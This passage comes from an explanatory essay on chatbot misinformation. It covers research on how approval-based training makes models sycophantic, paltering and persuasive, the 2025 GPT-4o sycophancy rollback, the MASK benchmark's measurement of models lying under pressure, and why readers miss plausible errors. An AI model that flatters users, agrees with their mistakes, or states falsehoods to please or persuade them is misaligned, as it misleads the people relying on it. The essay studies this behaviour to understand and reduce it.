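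Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had merely stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the same products and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. Their "Bullshit Index", which borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth, compares these probabilities with the model's claims:

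index = 1 − |correlation between probability and claim|

The index is close to 0 for a model that asserts what it gives a high probability and denies the rest. It is also close to 0 for a model that systematically asserts the opposite, so the researchers also check whether the correlation is positive or negative. The index is 1 if the claims are unrelated to the probabilities. RLHF raised it by 0.285. The model could still identify many of the facts when given a multiple-choice question, but its advice to customers followed them less closely.

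The researchers sorted misleading language into four categories: empty rhetoric, paltering, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. All four became more common in the shop. Paltering also did more damage each time it occurred. On the study's scale for the value of a customer's choice, the average loss linked to it grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss linked to unverified claims stayed just over 0.5.

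These numbers are close to a worst case, because the training rewarded how satisfied customers were before they found out what they had bought. In a broader test of 100 kinds of assistant, the four categories rose by only about 8% to 10%.

### Agreeing with the user's mistake

Reward models easily learn to favour sycophancy because people like being agreed with, whether or not they are right. Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with several publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections.

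The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the chatbot wrote more answers, the selected one agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often where corrections did. Across all the questions, a chatbot that had gone through full RLHF agreed with wrong beliefs more often than the version before RLHF.

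Raters' strong dislike of the worst answers doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose raters compare ten answers that agree with a user's mistake against one that corrects it. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but reject the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, 99% of the time. That one bad answer pulls the average reward for agreement slightly below the reward for the correction. Very light training would therefore make agreement a little rarer, but stronger training would make it more common, because the model can stop giving the dangerous answer and keep giving the other nine.

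Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, the problem should be worst when users rate the answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, but it fits the case of the 58-year-old in Leeds, who would give the false "yes" a thumbs-up in good faith.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on 28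 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check, though each had looked beneficial on its own. It is therefore hard to say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Testing missed the problem partly because the release process included no test for sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, so user approval influenced the decision to release the update as well as its training.

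### Warmth and accuracy

Making a chatbot friendlier can make it less accurate, even when nobody rates its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, then tested them on medicine, trivia, common myths and conspiracy theories.

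The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and about 12 when the message also expressed an emotion. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for each of the four subjects was below 9.

To check whether retraining itself had caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one, which scored lower on knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the warm models' increase in errors.

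The experiment involved no reward model, so it doesn't show that human approval caused these errors. But it suggests that if raters reward a warm tone, the model may become more likely to agree with mistakes, even when raters never reward the mistakes.

### Defending an answer under challenge

A chatbot can also try to persuade a doubtful user that its answer is right. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. Seventy-two consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies when consultants questioned its recommendation.

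At first the model added more statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. After further challenges it used a wider mix of tactics, such as showing its calculations, restating its logic and using "we" to present the exchange as a partnership. It might tell a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" and still recommend the same brand.

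GPT-4 conceded in tone but not in substance, whereas in the usual picture of sycophancy the model gives in. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when a user disputed an answer and asked "Are you sure?". Either response may please a user who can't tell which side is right, and can leave them with a false belief.

The study is weaker evidence about training than the experiments with RLHF. The researchers attribute the model's behaviour to a design that encourages engagement, but they observed one finished model and didn't compare versions trained in different ways. Stephen Downes points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a single correct answer. If it doesn't, the model may sometimes have been right to hold its position. Counting the model's tactics also doesn't show how many consultants changed their minds.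 *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model.

### Where approval makes answers more truthful

Some critics think that rewarding anything except truth must make a model less truthful. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument to Axios. DeVilling goes further in *The Polite Liar* (2025), claiming that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards truth.

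DeVilling's claim is too strong. Raters do reject errors they notice, and in the example with two answers, the right one earns the higher reward if raters notice the other's error more than 40% of the time. OpenAI lists correctness among its reward signals, alongside helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, corrections had the higher average reward on most questions. Post-training also seems to have helped models avoid the popular myths in TruthfulQA, although human ratings are only one part of post-training.

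Recent chatbots don't agree with everything. Those in NPR's test debunked most of the false stories, though GPT-5 did much worse in the separate test of false premises. These results are a rough guide to sycophancy, because a question can contain a false premise without the user saying they believe it. Wen, Liang and Ibrahim, each with colleagues, retrained models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects they found may differ in size in current chatbots.

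Preference training can reduce the number of errors and still make the remaining ones harder to spot. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Training removes 40 of the obvious errors, which raters dislike, and adds 10 subtle ones, which they don't notice. The total falls from 100 to 70, so the model has become more truthful. But the share of errors that are subtle has risen from 50% to 86%, and a user who catches only the obvious errors would now catch one in seven instead of half.

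### What reduces the effect

The best-supported remedy is to reward correctness directly, as Wen and colleagues did. This works for programs with thorough tests and for questions with known answers. It is harder for advice or summaries, where developers may have no answer key. For these, they could give raters more time, sources or expert help, so that more of them spot errors. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 30% to 60% would turn the wrong answer's advantage into a clear disadvantage.

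Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with two answers, a penalty of 0.3 would cancel the wrong answer's advantage. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. They haven't tested the penalty in a full training run, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when software picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Developers would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief.

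Discouraging all agreement would also cause problems, because users are often right. A chatbot that never backed down would behave as GPT-4 did with the consultants. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) therefore tests models with both misleading arguments and valid corrections over several turns. It finds a trend towards sycophancy in the newer models of the time and proposes Holistic DPO, a form of preference training, to remedy it.

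Asking a model to reason before it answers is not a reliable fix. Liang and colleagues found this increased paltering and empty rhetoric, most of all in GPT-4o-mini. Changes to the release process may help more. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block its release even when users like the model.

Users can check an answer outside the chat, as the consultants' study recommends. They can also ask without including their own guess, because in tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, adding a wrong belief to the question raised the error rates of both the original and the warm models. The 58-year-old in Leeds would do better to ask, "At what age do prescriptions become free in England?"

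## Why readers accept plausible errors and pass them on

Suppose the 58-year-old in Leeds asks the neutral question, and the chatbot replies, "Prescriptions in England are free from age 58, under rules introduced in 2023." This is false, but only someone who already knew the rule would notice, and people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. They can look for an official page or judge the answer by its fluency, detail, links and tone, and by whether the parts they recognise are right.

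These cues work fairly well with people. Someone who gives dates, exceptions and sources has usually researched them, because making them up convincingly is hard. A language model produces a false date as easily as a true one, so detail is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Correct statements elsewhere in the answer are also weak evidence, since a model can state the well-documented Welsh rule correctly and still get the English price wrong.

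### Long and confident answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers, with explanations, from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some read answers to trivia questions, and others read answers to exam questions in subjects that few of them had studied.

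To score the estimates, the researchers compared every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50%. The participants' estimates scored 59–60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75–78%. The models therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it.

The people given exam questions also chose an answer, and across both experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

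A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length and wording of the explanations. People trusted explanations containing "I am sure" more than those containing "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence giving the answer and the model's confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

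The models are old, and the researchers chose questions the models found hard, so the models got only 50–63% right. People used to a better chatbot may have had good reason to expect higher accuracy. That could explain some of their overconfidence, but not why they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even people who are looking for errors can be swayed by length. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics from the research team evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. When the researchers asked about passengers' rights after a bus delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and the others wrote between 386 and 914. The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were relevant. One evaluator marked an answer down for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although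 the question had asked for only one.

They also missed information that was out of place. A chatbot planning a trip to Japan in mid-May recommended cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. In another test, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes in the same field as if they answered the question, and none of the evaluators objected.

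Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the researchers used only three evaluators and changed both the questions and the marking forms between rounds. The study is more useful for showing how trained readers can miss errors. The evaluators often confused correctness with depth, and they gave one answer about a travel schedule the lowest, middle and highest scores for relevance.

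### Friendly answers

A chatty style can make even an absurd claim more believable. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, report an experiment in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news report, one answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

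People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people commonly assume machines are mechanical and lack human judgment, and that a chatty style seems to weaken this assumption. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the result doesn't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or just makes them trust everything more.

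Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Some participants got neutral answers, while others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to say more.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. If 40% agreed with the neutral version, for example, about 57% would agree with the warm one. Warmth probably increases agreement in general, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. The estimate for right answers was almost as large and only just missed significance. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided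 what to trust.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. If both results hold for current chatbots, a friendlier one could make more mistakes, and readers could believe more of them.

### Who checks an answer

Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who already trusted chatbots were much less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference, so the wrong answers evidently didn't look more suspicious.

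Opening more of these pages didn't make people more accurate either, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on which the web is confusing. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which does have more than any country but is a French territory. For every question, the wrong answer often appeared in search results, so a quick search could seem to confirm it. Searching would probably help more with ordinary questions.

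People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from the tools. The sample was also unusual, because most people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who accepted more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and copy whole sections. Some hesitated and checked by asking the chatbot a follow-up question, but then accepted the error anyway. These are correlations, so haste or lack of interest might have led people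 both to copy and to accept errors.

People also accept errors on questions where the model has little confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 such questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A developer who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer may therefore gain little if the reviewer sees the model's answer first.

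### Whether warnings, links and checking tools help

Links are the most common aid to checking, but they also make an answer look reliable. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans search results on nine subjects, including vaccines and inflation. Adding links to an AI answer increased people's trust in it, and broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. The increase was significant on three of the nine subjects. Links also encouraged some checking, since people clicked more and spent longer on the results.

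Few people seem to follow the links a chatbot provides. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, only 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened came from these links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. The survey measured intentions rather than actual clicks, and it was part of a study for a publishers' body, whose members lose traffic when people don't click. Still, both results suggest that people usually won't notice when a link doesn't support the answer.

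More precise links may work better. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about a dataset and links each claim to the data behind it. The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. When the chatbot sometimes made errors, people rated its wrong claims as less accurate with these links than with computer code or no explanation. When it made no errors, the links made its correct claims seem more accurate. Checking a claim against one dataset is much easier than searching a long web page for the relevant sentence, so the benefit may be smaller for everyday questions.

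Warnings can reduce trust without helping people find errors. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting showing where the model was more or less certain reduced trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. They measured trust, not whether people spotted mistakes, so some of the lost trust may have been in accurate statements.

Liao and Sundar compared a small warning icon, a button that people had to click to check the answer, an optional button and no aid. According to McVerry, the icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, but this is less of a problem with the compulsory button because everyone had to click it. A more serious limit is that the researchers knew every answer was false. A real checking tool would have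 to work out whether an answer was false, and it could wrongly reassure people if it relied on the same bad pages as the chatbot.

Another approach is to make the chatbot's wording match its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses in which the two matched, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. People then judged more accurately how reliable the answers were. But they didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, which someone at home could look up.

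This approach depends on the model estimating accurately when it is likely to be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks. The wording would therefore be least reliable on hard questions, where people most need a warning.

### How many errors go unnoticed

The harm from a type of error depends on both how often it occurs and how often people miss it. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are gibberish and 500 are plausible but wrong. If readers notice 99% of the gibberish and 30% of the plausible errors, they miss two gibberish answers and 350 plausible errors. Plausible errors are only 2.5 times as common as gibberish in this example, but readers miss 175 times as many of them.

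These numbers are made up, but readers could realistically notice only 30% of plausible errors. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved between about 30% and 70% of wrong answers, depending on the task and the model's training. With the figures above, eliminating all gibberish would prevent two unnoticed errors, while getting readers to notice 31% of plausible errors instead of 30% would prevent five.

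A more accurate model makes fewer errors, but people may check it less. If e is the number of errors and d is the share that people notice, the number of unnoticed errors is e(1 − d). With 1 for the old model and 2 for the new one, unnoticed errors rise only if:

e₂(1 − d₂) > e₁(1 − d₁)

Suppose the new model cuts plausible errors from 500 to 250. If readers used to notice 30% of them, 350 went unnoticed. That number can't rise, because only 250 errors remain even if readers now notice none. But if readers used to notice 60% and now notice only 10%, unnoticed errors rise from 200 to 225.

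| Share noticed before | Unnoticed errors before | When halving the errors increases the unnoticed total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 350 | Never |
| 50% | 250 | Never |
| 60% | 200 | If readers now notice less than 20% |
| 75% | 125 | If readers now notice less than 50% |
| 90% | 50 | If readers now notice less than 80% |

Careful readers therefore have the most to lose. If a new model makes half as many errors, a casual reader who used to miss most of them will let fewer through, even if they miss all that remain. An editor who used to catch 90% would let more through than before if they caught less than 80% of the new model's errors.

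This comparison assumes that people ask the same number of questions. If a better model led them to ask twice as many, there would again be 500 errors, and readers who noticed 30% would again miss 350. But they would have twice as many answers, most of them correct, so they wouldn't necessarily be worse off. The total harm could also rise if people began to trust the chatbot with more serious questions.

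### Whether people check less as models improve

It can be sensible to check a better model less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long someone should spend checking a draft if each extra minute costs time but a missed error costs more later. The chance of missing an error falls as the checker keeps looking. The best time to stop is when the remaining risk of an error reaches this level:

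remaining risk = κ/(c − R)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the time lost if it is missed and R is the time it takes to fix it, all in minutes. In Lijo's example these are 5, 600 and 10, so the checker should stop when the remaining risk falls to about 0.85%.

The formula doesn't include the model's error rate. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each one. If a better model halves that to 5%, about 9 minutes is enough. In both cases, about 85 of every 10,000 drafts go out with an error. The better model saves time but doesn't reduce the number of unnoticed errors, unless it becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

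The result is worse if the checker trusts the model too much. Someone who believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is 5% won't check, so 500 of every 10,000 drafts will go out with an error.

Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Lijo acknowledges that this isn't direct evidence about people.

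The evidence about people is less direct. Li and Aral found that participants with more trust in AI search results spent less time evaluating them, and Yazan and colleagues found that people with more trust in chatbots checked less. Both studies compared different people, so neither shows that the same person checks less as a chatbot improves.

Interviews suggest that some people do check an AI system's work less after it has done well. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they examined a system's work at first, but after seeing it do a good job, "then I become mindless". Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much, so a better model is only one possible reason for checking less.

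The same researchers then had 36 people work with an AI agent on programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt highly confident.

Obvious errors may also remind people to check. One interviewee said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking. If developers remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, users will get fewer of these reminders. Dissanayake and colleagues don't know how long a reminder's effect lasts.

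A run of good answers is weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, it still has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of giving ten correct answers in a row. In Lijo's example, someone would need to check 352 drafts without finding an error to conclude with 95% confidence that checking was no longer worthwhile, and few people would check that many before trusting a chatbot.

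Workplaces also affect how much people check. Axios describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. In that situation, a manager who reviewed a sample of the work might do more good than another on-screen warning.

### How errors enter books, courts and the web

Errors that a chatbot's user misses can reach people who never used the chatbot. According to Axios, The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in 2026, a reporter who covered AI lost their job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Both writers were writing about AI, so general knowledge of the subject evidently wasn't enough to prevent the errors.

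Publication can make an error more believable. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows where it came from, but someone reading a book will probably assume that the author or publisher checked the quotations. People in publishing may make similar assumptions about each other. Suppose a writer, an editor and a fact-checker each have a 30% chance of noticing an invented quotation. If they all check independently, it gets through about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the editor and fact-checker both assume that the writer checked it and skip the check, it gets through 70% of the time.

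Courts are better placed to catch invented sources. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases in a filing, and legal databases make it easy to check whether they exist. The 1,598 US court cases that a public tracker had identified by June 2026 therefore reflect unusually good detection as well as frequent invention. The tracker still counts only the cases that somebody noticed. A filing that cites a real case but slightly misstates the ruling is harder to catch, because the case appears in the database. Books and reports have no opposing side with a duty to look for errors, so finding fewer inventions in them wouldn't show that they contain fewer.

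Errors can also return to chatbots through the web. Suppose a chatbot invents a 4 pm Boxing Day closing time for a Cardiff pharmacy, and someone copies it into a local guide. Another chatbot searches the web, finds the guide and gives the same time with a link. Asking again or trying a different chatbot is then less likely to expose the error.

In an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, single pages on thinly covered topics reached chatbots' answers. The researchers wrote the pages themselves, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots' own errors spread this way. The risk is probably greatest on obscure subjects, where models produce more made-up claims and few accurate pages contradict them.

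## What is gained and lost by treating misinformation as model behaviour

The behavioural framing describes misinformation as something a model does when someone prompts it, and measures it by counting bad outputs. If a tester asked a chatbot when the Cardiff pharmacy closes on Boxing Day and got the invented time from the local guide, the tester would mark the answer wrong and add one to the model's count of errors. Words such as "hallucinates", "lies" and "flatters" suit this framing because they make the model the one that acts.

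Most research on wrong answers depends on treating misinformation as model behaviour. But counting a model's wrong answers leaves out the person who copied the wrong closing time, the guide that published it and the company that let its chatbot answer from such pages.

### Why testers count outputs

Treating misinformation as model behaviour gives testers outputs that are easy to collect and compare, which a general worry that chatbots are bad for public knowledge does not. A tester can put the same 1,000 questions to two models, find that one gets 50 wrong and the other 30, and calculate that chance would rarely produce such a large gap. Someone else can repeat the test a year later. Developers can also train on the results by lowering the reward for answers like the wrong ones.

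Counting false statements also avoids the question of whether models have beliefs, because a false price is false whether or not the model believes it.

Naming a fault also makes it easier to assign responsibility for it. Once OpenAI described the problem with its GPT-4o update as sycophancy, it could promise to test for sycophancy, and outsiders could ask whether it had kept that promise.

### A standard for what a system states

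A year before ChatGPT appeared, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard that judges AI systems by their statements. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. For every statement S:

truthful: if the system states S, then S is true

honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S

"Truthful AI" recommends judging systems by whether what they say is true, rather than by whether they believe it, partly because it may be impossible to tell what a system believes. A developer who wanted to escape a rule requiring honesty could build a system that nobody can interpret. Such a rule could also reward delusion. Suppose a shop's chatbot earns a higher reward for calling a coat waterproof but may state only what it believes. Training could satisfy both demands by making the chatbot believe that the coat is waterproof, whether or not it is.

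No system can be right every time, so the proposed standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An evaluator would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject and how much certainty the field requires. The invented £4.20 prescription charge might have been excusable from GPT-3, but it would be negligent from a chatbot that can search the web.

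The evaluator would ignore why the system made the statement and how a particular listener reacted. Evans and colleagues considered a standard against damaging falsehoods but thought it too hard to apply. Somebody would have to trace the damage, and people who don't realise a system has deceived them can't report it.

A system can always meet the standard by staying silent, and usually by expressing enough doubt. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Systems could therefore fill their answers with caveats, although the researchers expect users to prefer systems that avoid unnecessary ones.

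Evans and colleagues imagine one set of institutions certifying systems before release and another ruling on complaints afterwards. They take seriously the possibility that political interests could capture these institutions for propaganda or censorship, since whoever controls them also controls what counts as true. As safeguards, they suggest treating many rulings as provisional, giving little weight to precedent and letting systems propose unpopular views if the systems are open about the disagreement.

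### Telling lies from mistakes

Evans and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to measure the honesty of an arbitrary AI system. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found a way to approximate it using only the system's outputs. They wrote 1,500 test cases, each about a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

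In each case, the researchers gave the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement that the truth would spoil. They also asked it about the fact three times without that pressure. If those three answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief, and they counted a statement under pressure that contradicted this belief as a lie. They scored accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

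The table applies these definitions to the question of whether a patient in Wales pays for prescriptions, which are free there. The last column shows whether the answer under pressure is truthful in Evans and colleagues' sense.

| Answer when asked plainly | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free | £9.90 | Yes | No | No |
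| £9.90 | £9.90 | No | Yes | No |
| £9.90 | Free | No | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model counts as lying even though its statement under pressure is true, because the statement contradicts what it said when asked plainly.

Of ten leading models from early 2025 or before, Grok 2 lied most often (63% of cases) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (about 27%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were usually more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Developers may therefore be wrong to present a better score on a factual test as progress in honesty, which Ren and colleagues complain they often do.

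The researchers measure a model's beliefs by its outputs, so the test doesn't show whether models believe anything. They also assume an intention to mislead based on how they wrote each case. Some cases ask the model to help deceive other people, which is a different problem from misinforming someone who asked in good faith. Evasion doesn't count as lying, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

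### Five cases that test the framing

A count of false answers can miss part of the problem because testers count too narrowly, which they can correct, or because that part lies outside the model, where no test of the model will find it.

| Case | What a count of false answers shows | Is the gap one of principle or of usual practice? |
|---|---|---|
| A model accurately relays a false source | An error by the model | Principle, for errors that only a better source could prevent |
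| True statements mislead a reader | No error | Usual practice |
| One answer misleads one reader and not another | The same mark for both | Usual practice, if testers can specify the reader |
| A low error rate across billions of answers | A low error rate | Mostly usual practice |
| A company stops its chatbot refusing news questions | More false answers, and perhaps more correct ones | Principle |

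NewsGuard was right to count six false answers when six chatbots repeated the rumour about a Chinese cargo plane, because readers who believed those answers were misinformed. Under Ren and colleagues' definitions, though, a model that believed the story would be honest. Evans and colleagues would impose no penalty if the system had good reason to trust its source, and a report in a national newspaper is a fairly good reason.

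A model's score on such questions depends partly on what is on the web, and most of the major errors Full Fact listed came before Full Fact had published an article on the claim. Testers can control for this by giving every model the same fixed set of pages. But if every page a model can find is wrong, the model can avoid the error only by declining to answer or expressing doubt, and readers won't get the right answer from it until someone else publishes a correction.

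Testers usually choose not to count true answers that mislead. Evans and colleagues want systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements, but they think this standard is too vague to enforce at first. MASK excludes omissions for a similar reason. Yet choosing which facts to mention is also model behaviour, and JANUS measured it by comparing summaries written with and without a goal.

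Evans and colleagues propose a partial remedy they call truthfulness amplification. A user who suspects an answer can ask the system, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" If the system falsely answered "no", it would break the rule against negligent falsehoods. The question helps only people who are already suspicious, and the reader in Leeds who learned that most prescription items are free had no reason to ask it.

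An answer is harder to mark when it is right for some readers and wrong for others. Suppose 1,000 people ask what a prescription costs without saying where they live, and the chatbot tells them all "£9.90 per item". The answer is wrong for the 50 whose doctors and pharmacies are in Wales and right for the other 950, who are in England with no exemption. A tester who marks it by the English rule finds no errors, and one who marks it by the Welsh rule finds 1,000. Neither can tell from the text alone that it misinformed 50 people.

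A tester could get the right figure by inventing an asker for each question, with an address and an age that the model doesn't see, and marking whether the answer is correct for that person. A model that asked where the person lived, or said which people its answer applied to, would then score better than one that guessed. The tester would still be measuring behaviour, but would be judging each answer together with its reader instead of judging the answer alone.

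The scale of misinformation depends partly on how many answers a service gives. With an error rate of 0.1%, a service that gives 2 billion answers a day would give 2 million wrong ones. Allen, Watts and Rand accounted for scale in vaccine headlines by combining each headline's effect with its number of views.

The distribution of errors also matters. The 2 million wrong answers might concern 2 million different questions, or they might all give the same wrong date for an election. The error rate is the same either way, but neighbours who compare answers about the election will confirm each other's mistake. A tester who picks 1,000 questions from a long list of different ones will almost certainly miss the election question. If the tester picks 1,000 from the questions people actually send, including repeats, the chance of including it is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Better sampling would therefore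 catch much of what can't be seen from the usual error rate. But no test of a model can show how many people depend on it, because that is a fact about the market.

A company can decide that its model should stop refusing questions. Suppose the model would get 65 of 100 difficult news questions right, but the company has told it to decline them all. When the company lifts the rule, the model gives 65 correct answers and 35 false ones, although its ability to judge the news hasn't changed. NewsGuard recorded a shift of this kind, in which refusals disappeared while both true and false answers became more common. A count of answers records the result of such a decision, but not who made it, what they knew about the likely errors or why they thought the correct answers were worth the false ones.

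Refusing to answer can also do harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that models which decline to discuss genocide or violence against an ethnic group can help erase those events from history. A standard that always permits silence gives no grounds for objecting to such refusals.

### "Bullshit"

Of the several alternatives that critics of the usual framing have proposed, the bluntest is "bullshit". In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater use the word in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, a sense that normally tracks the world has failed. A chatbot, they argue, produces humanlike text without ever trying to represent the world,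 so it is bullshitting even when its answers are true.

Critics of the word "hallucination" think it gives the public a wrong idea of how the technology works and encourages people to treat programs as human. It may also shift blame from programmers and users to the software.

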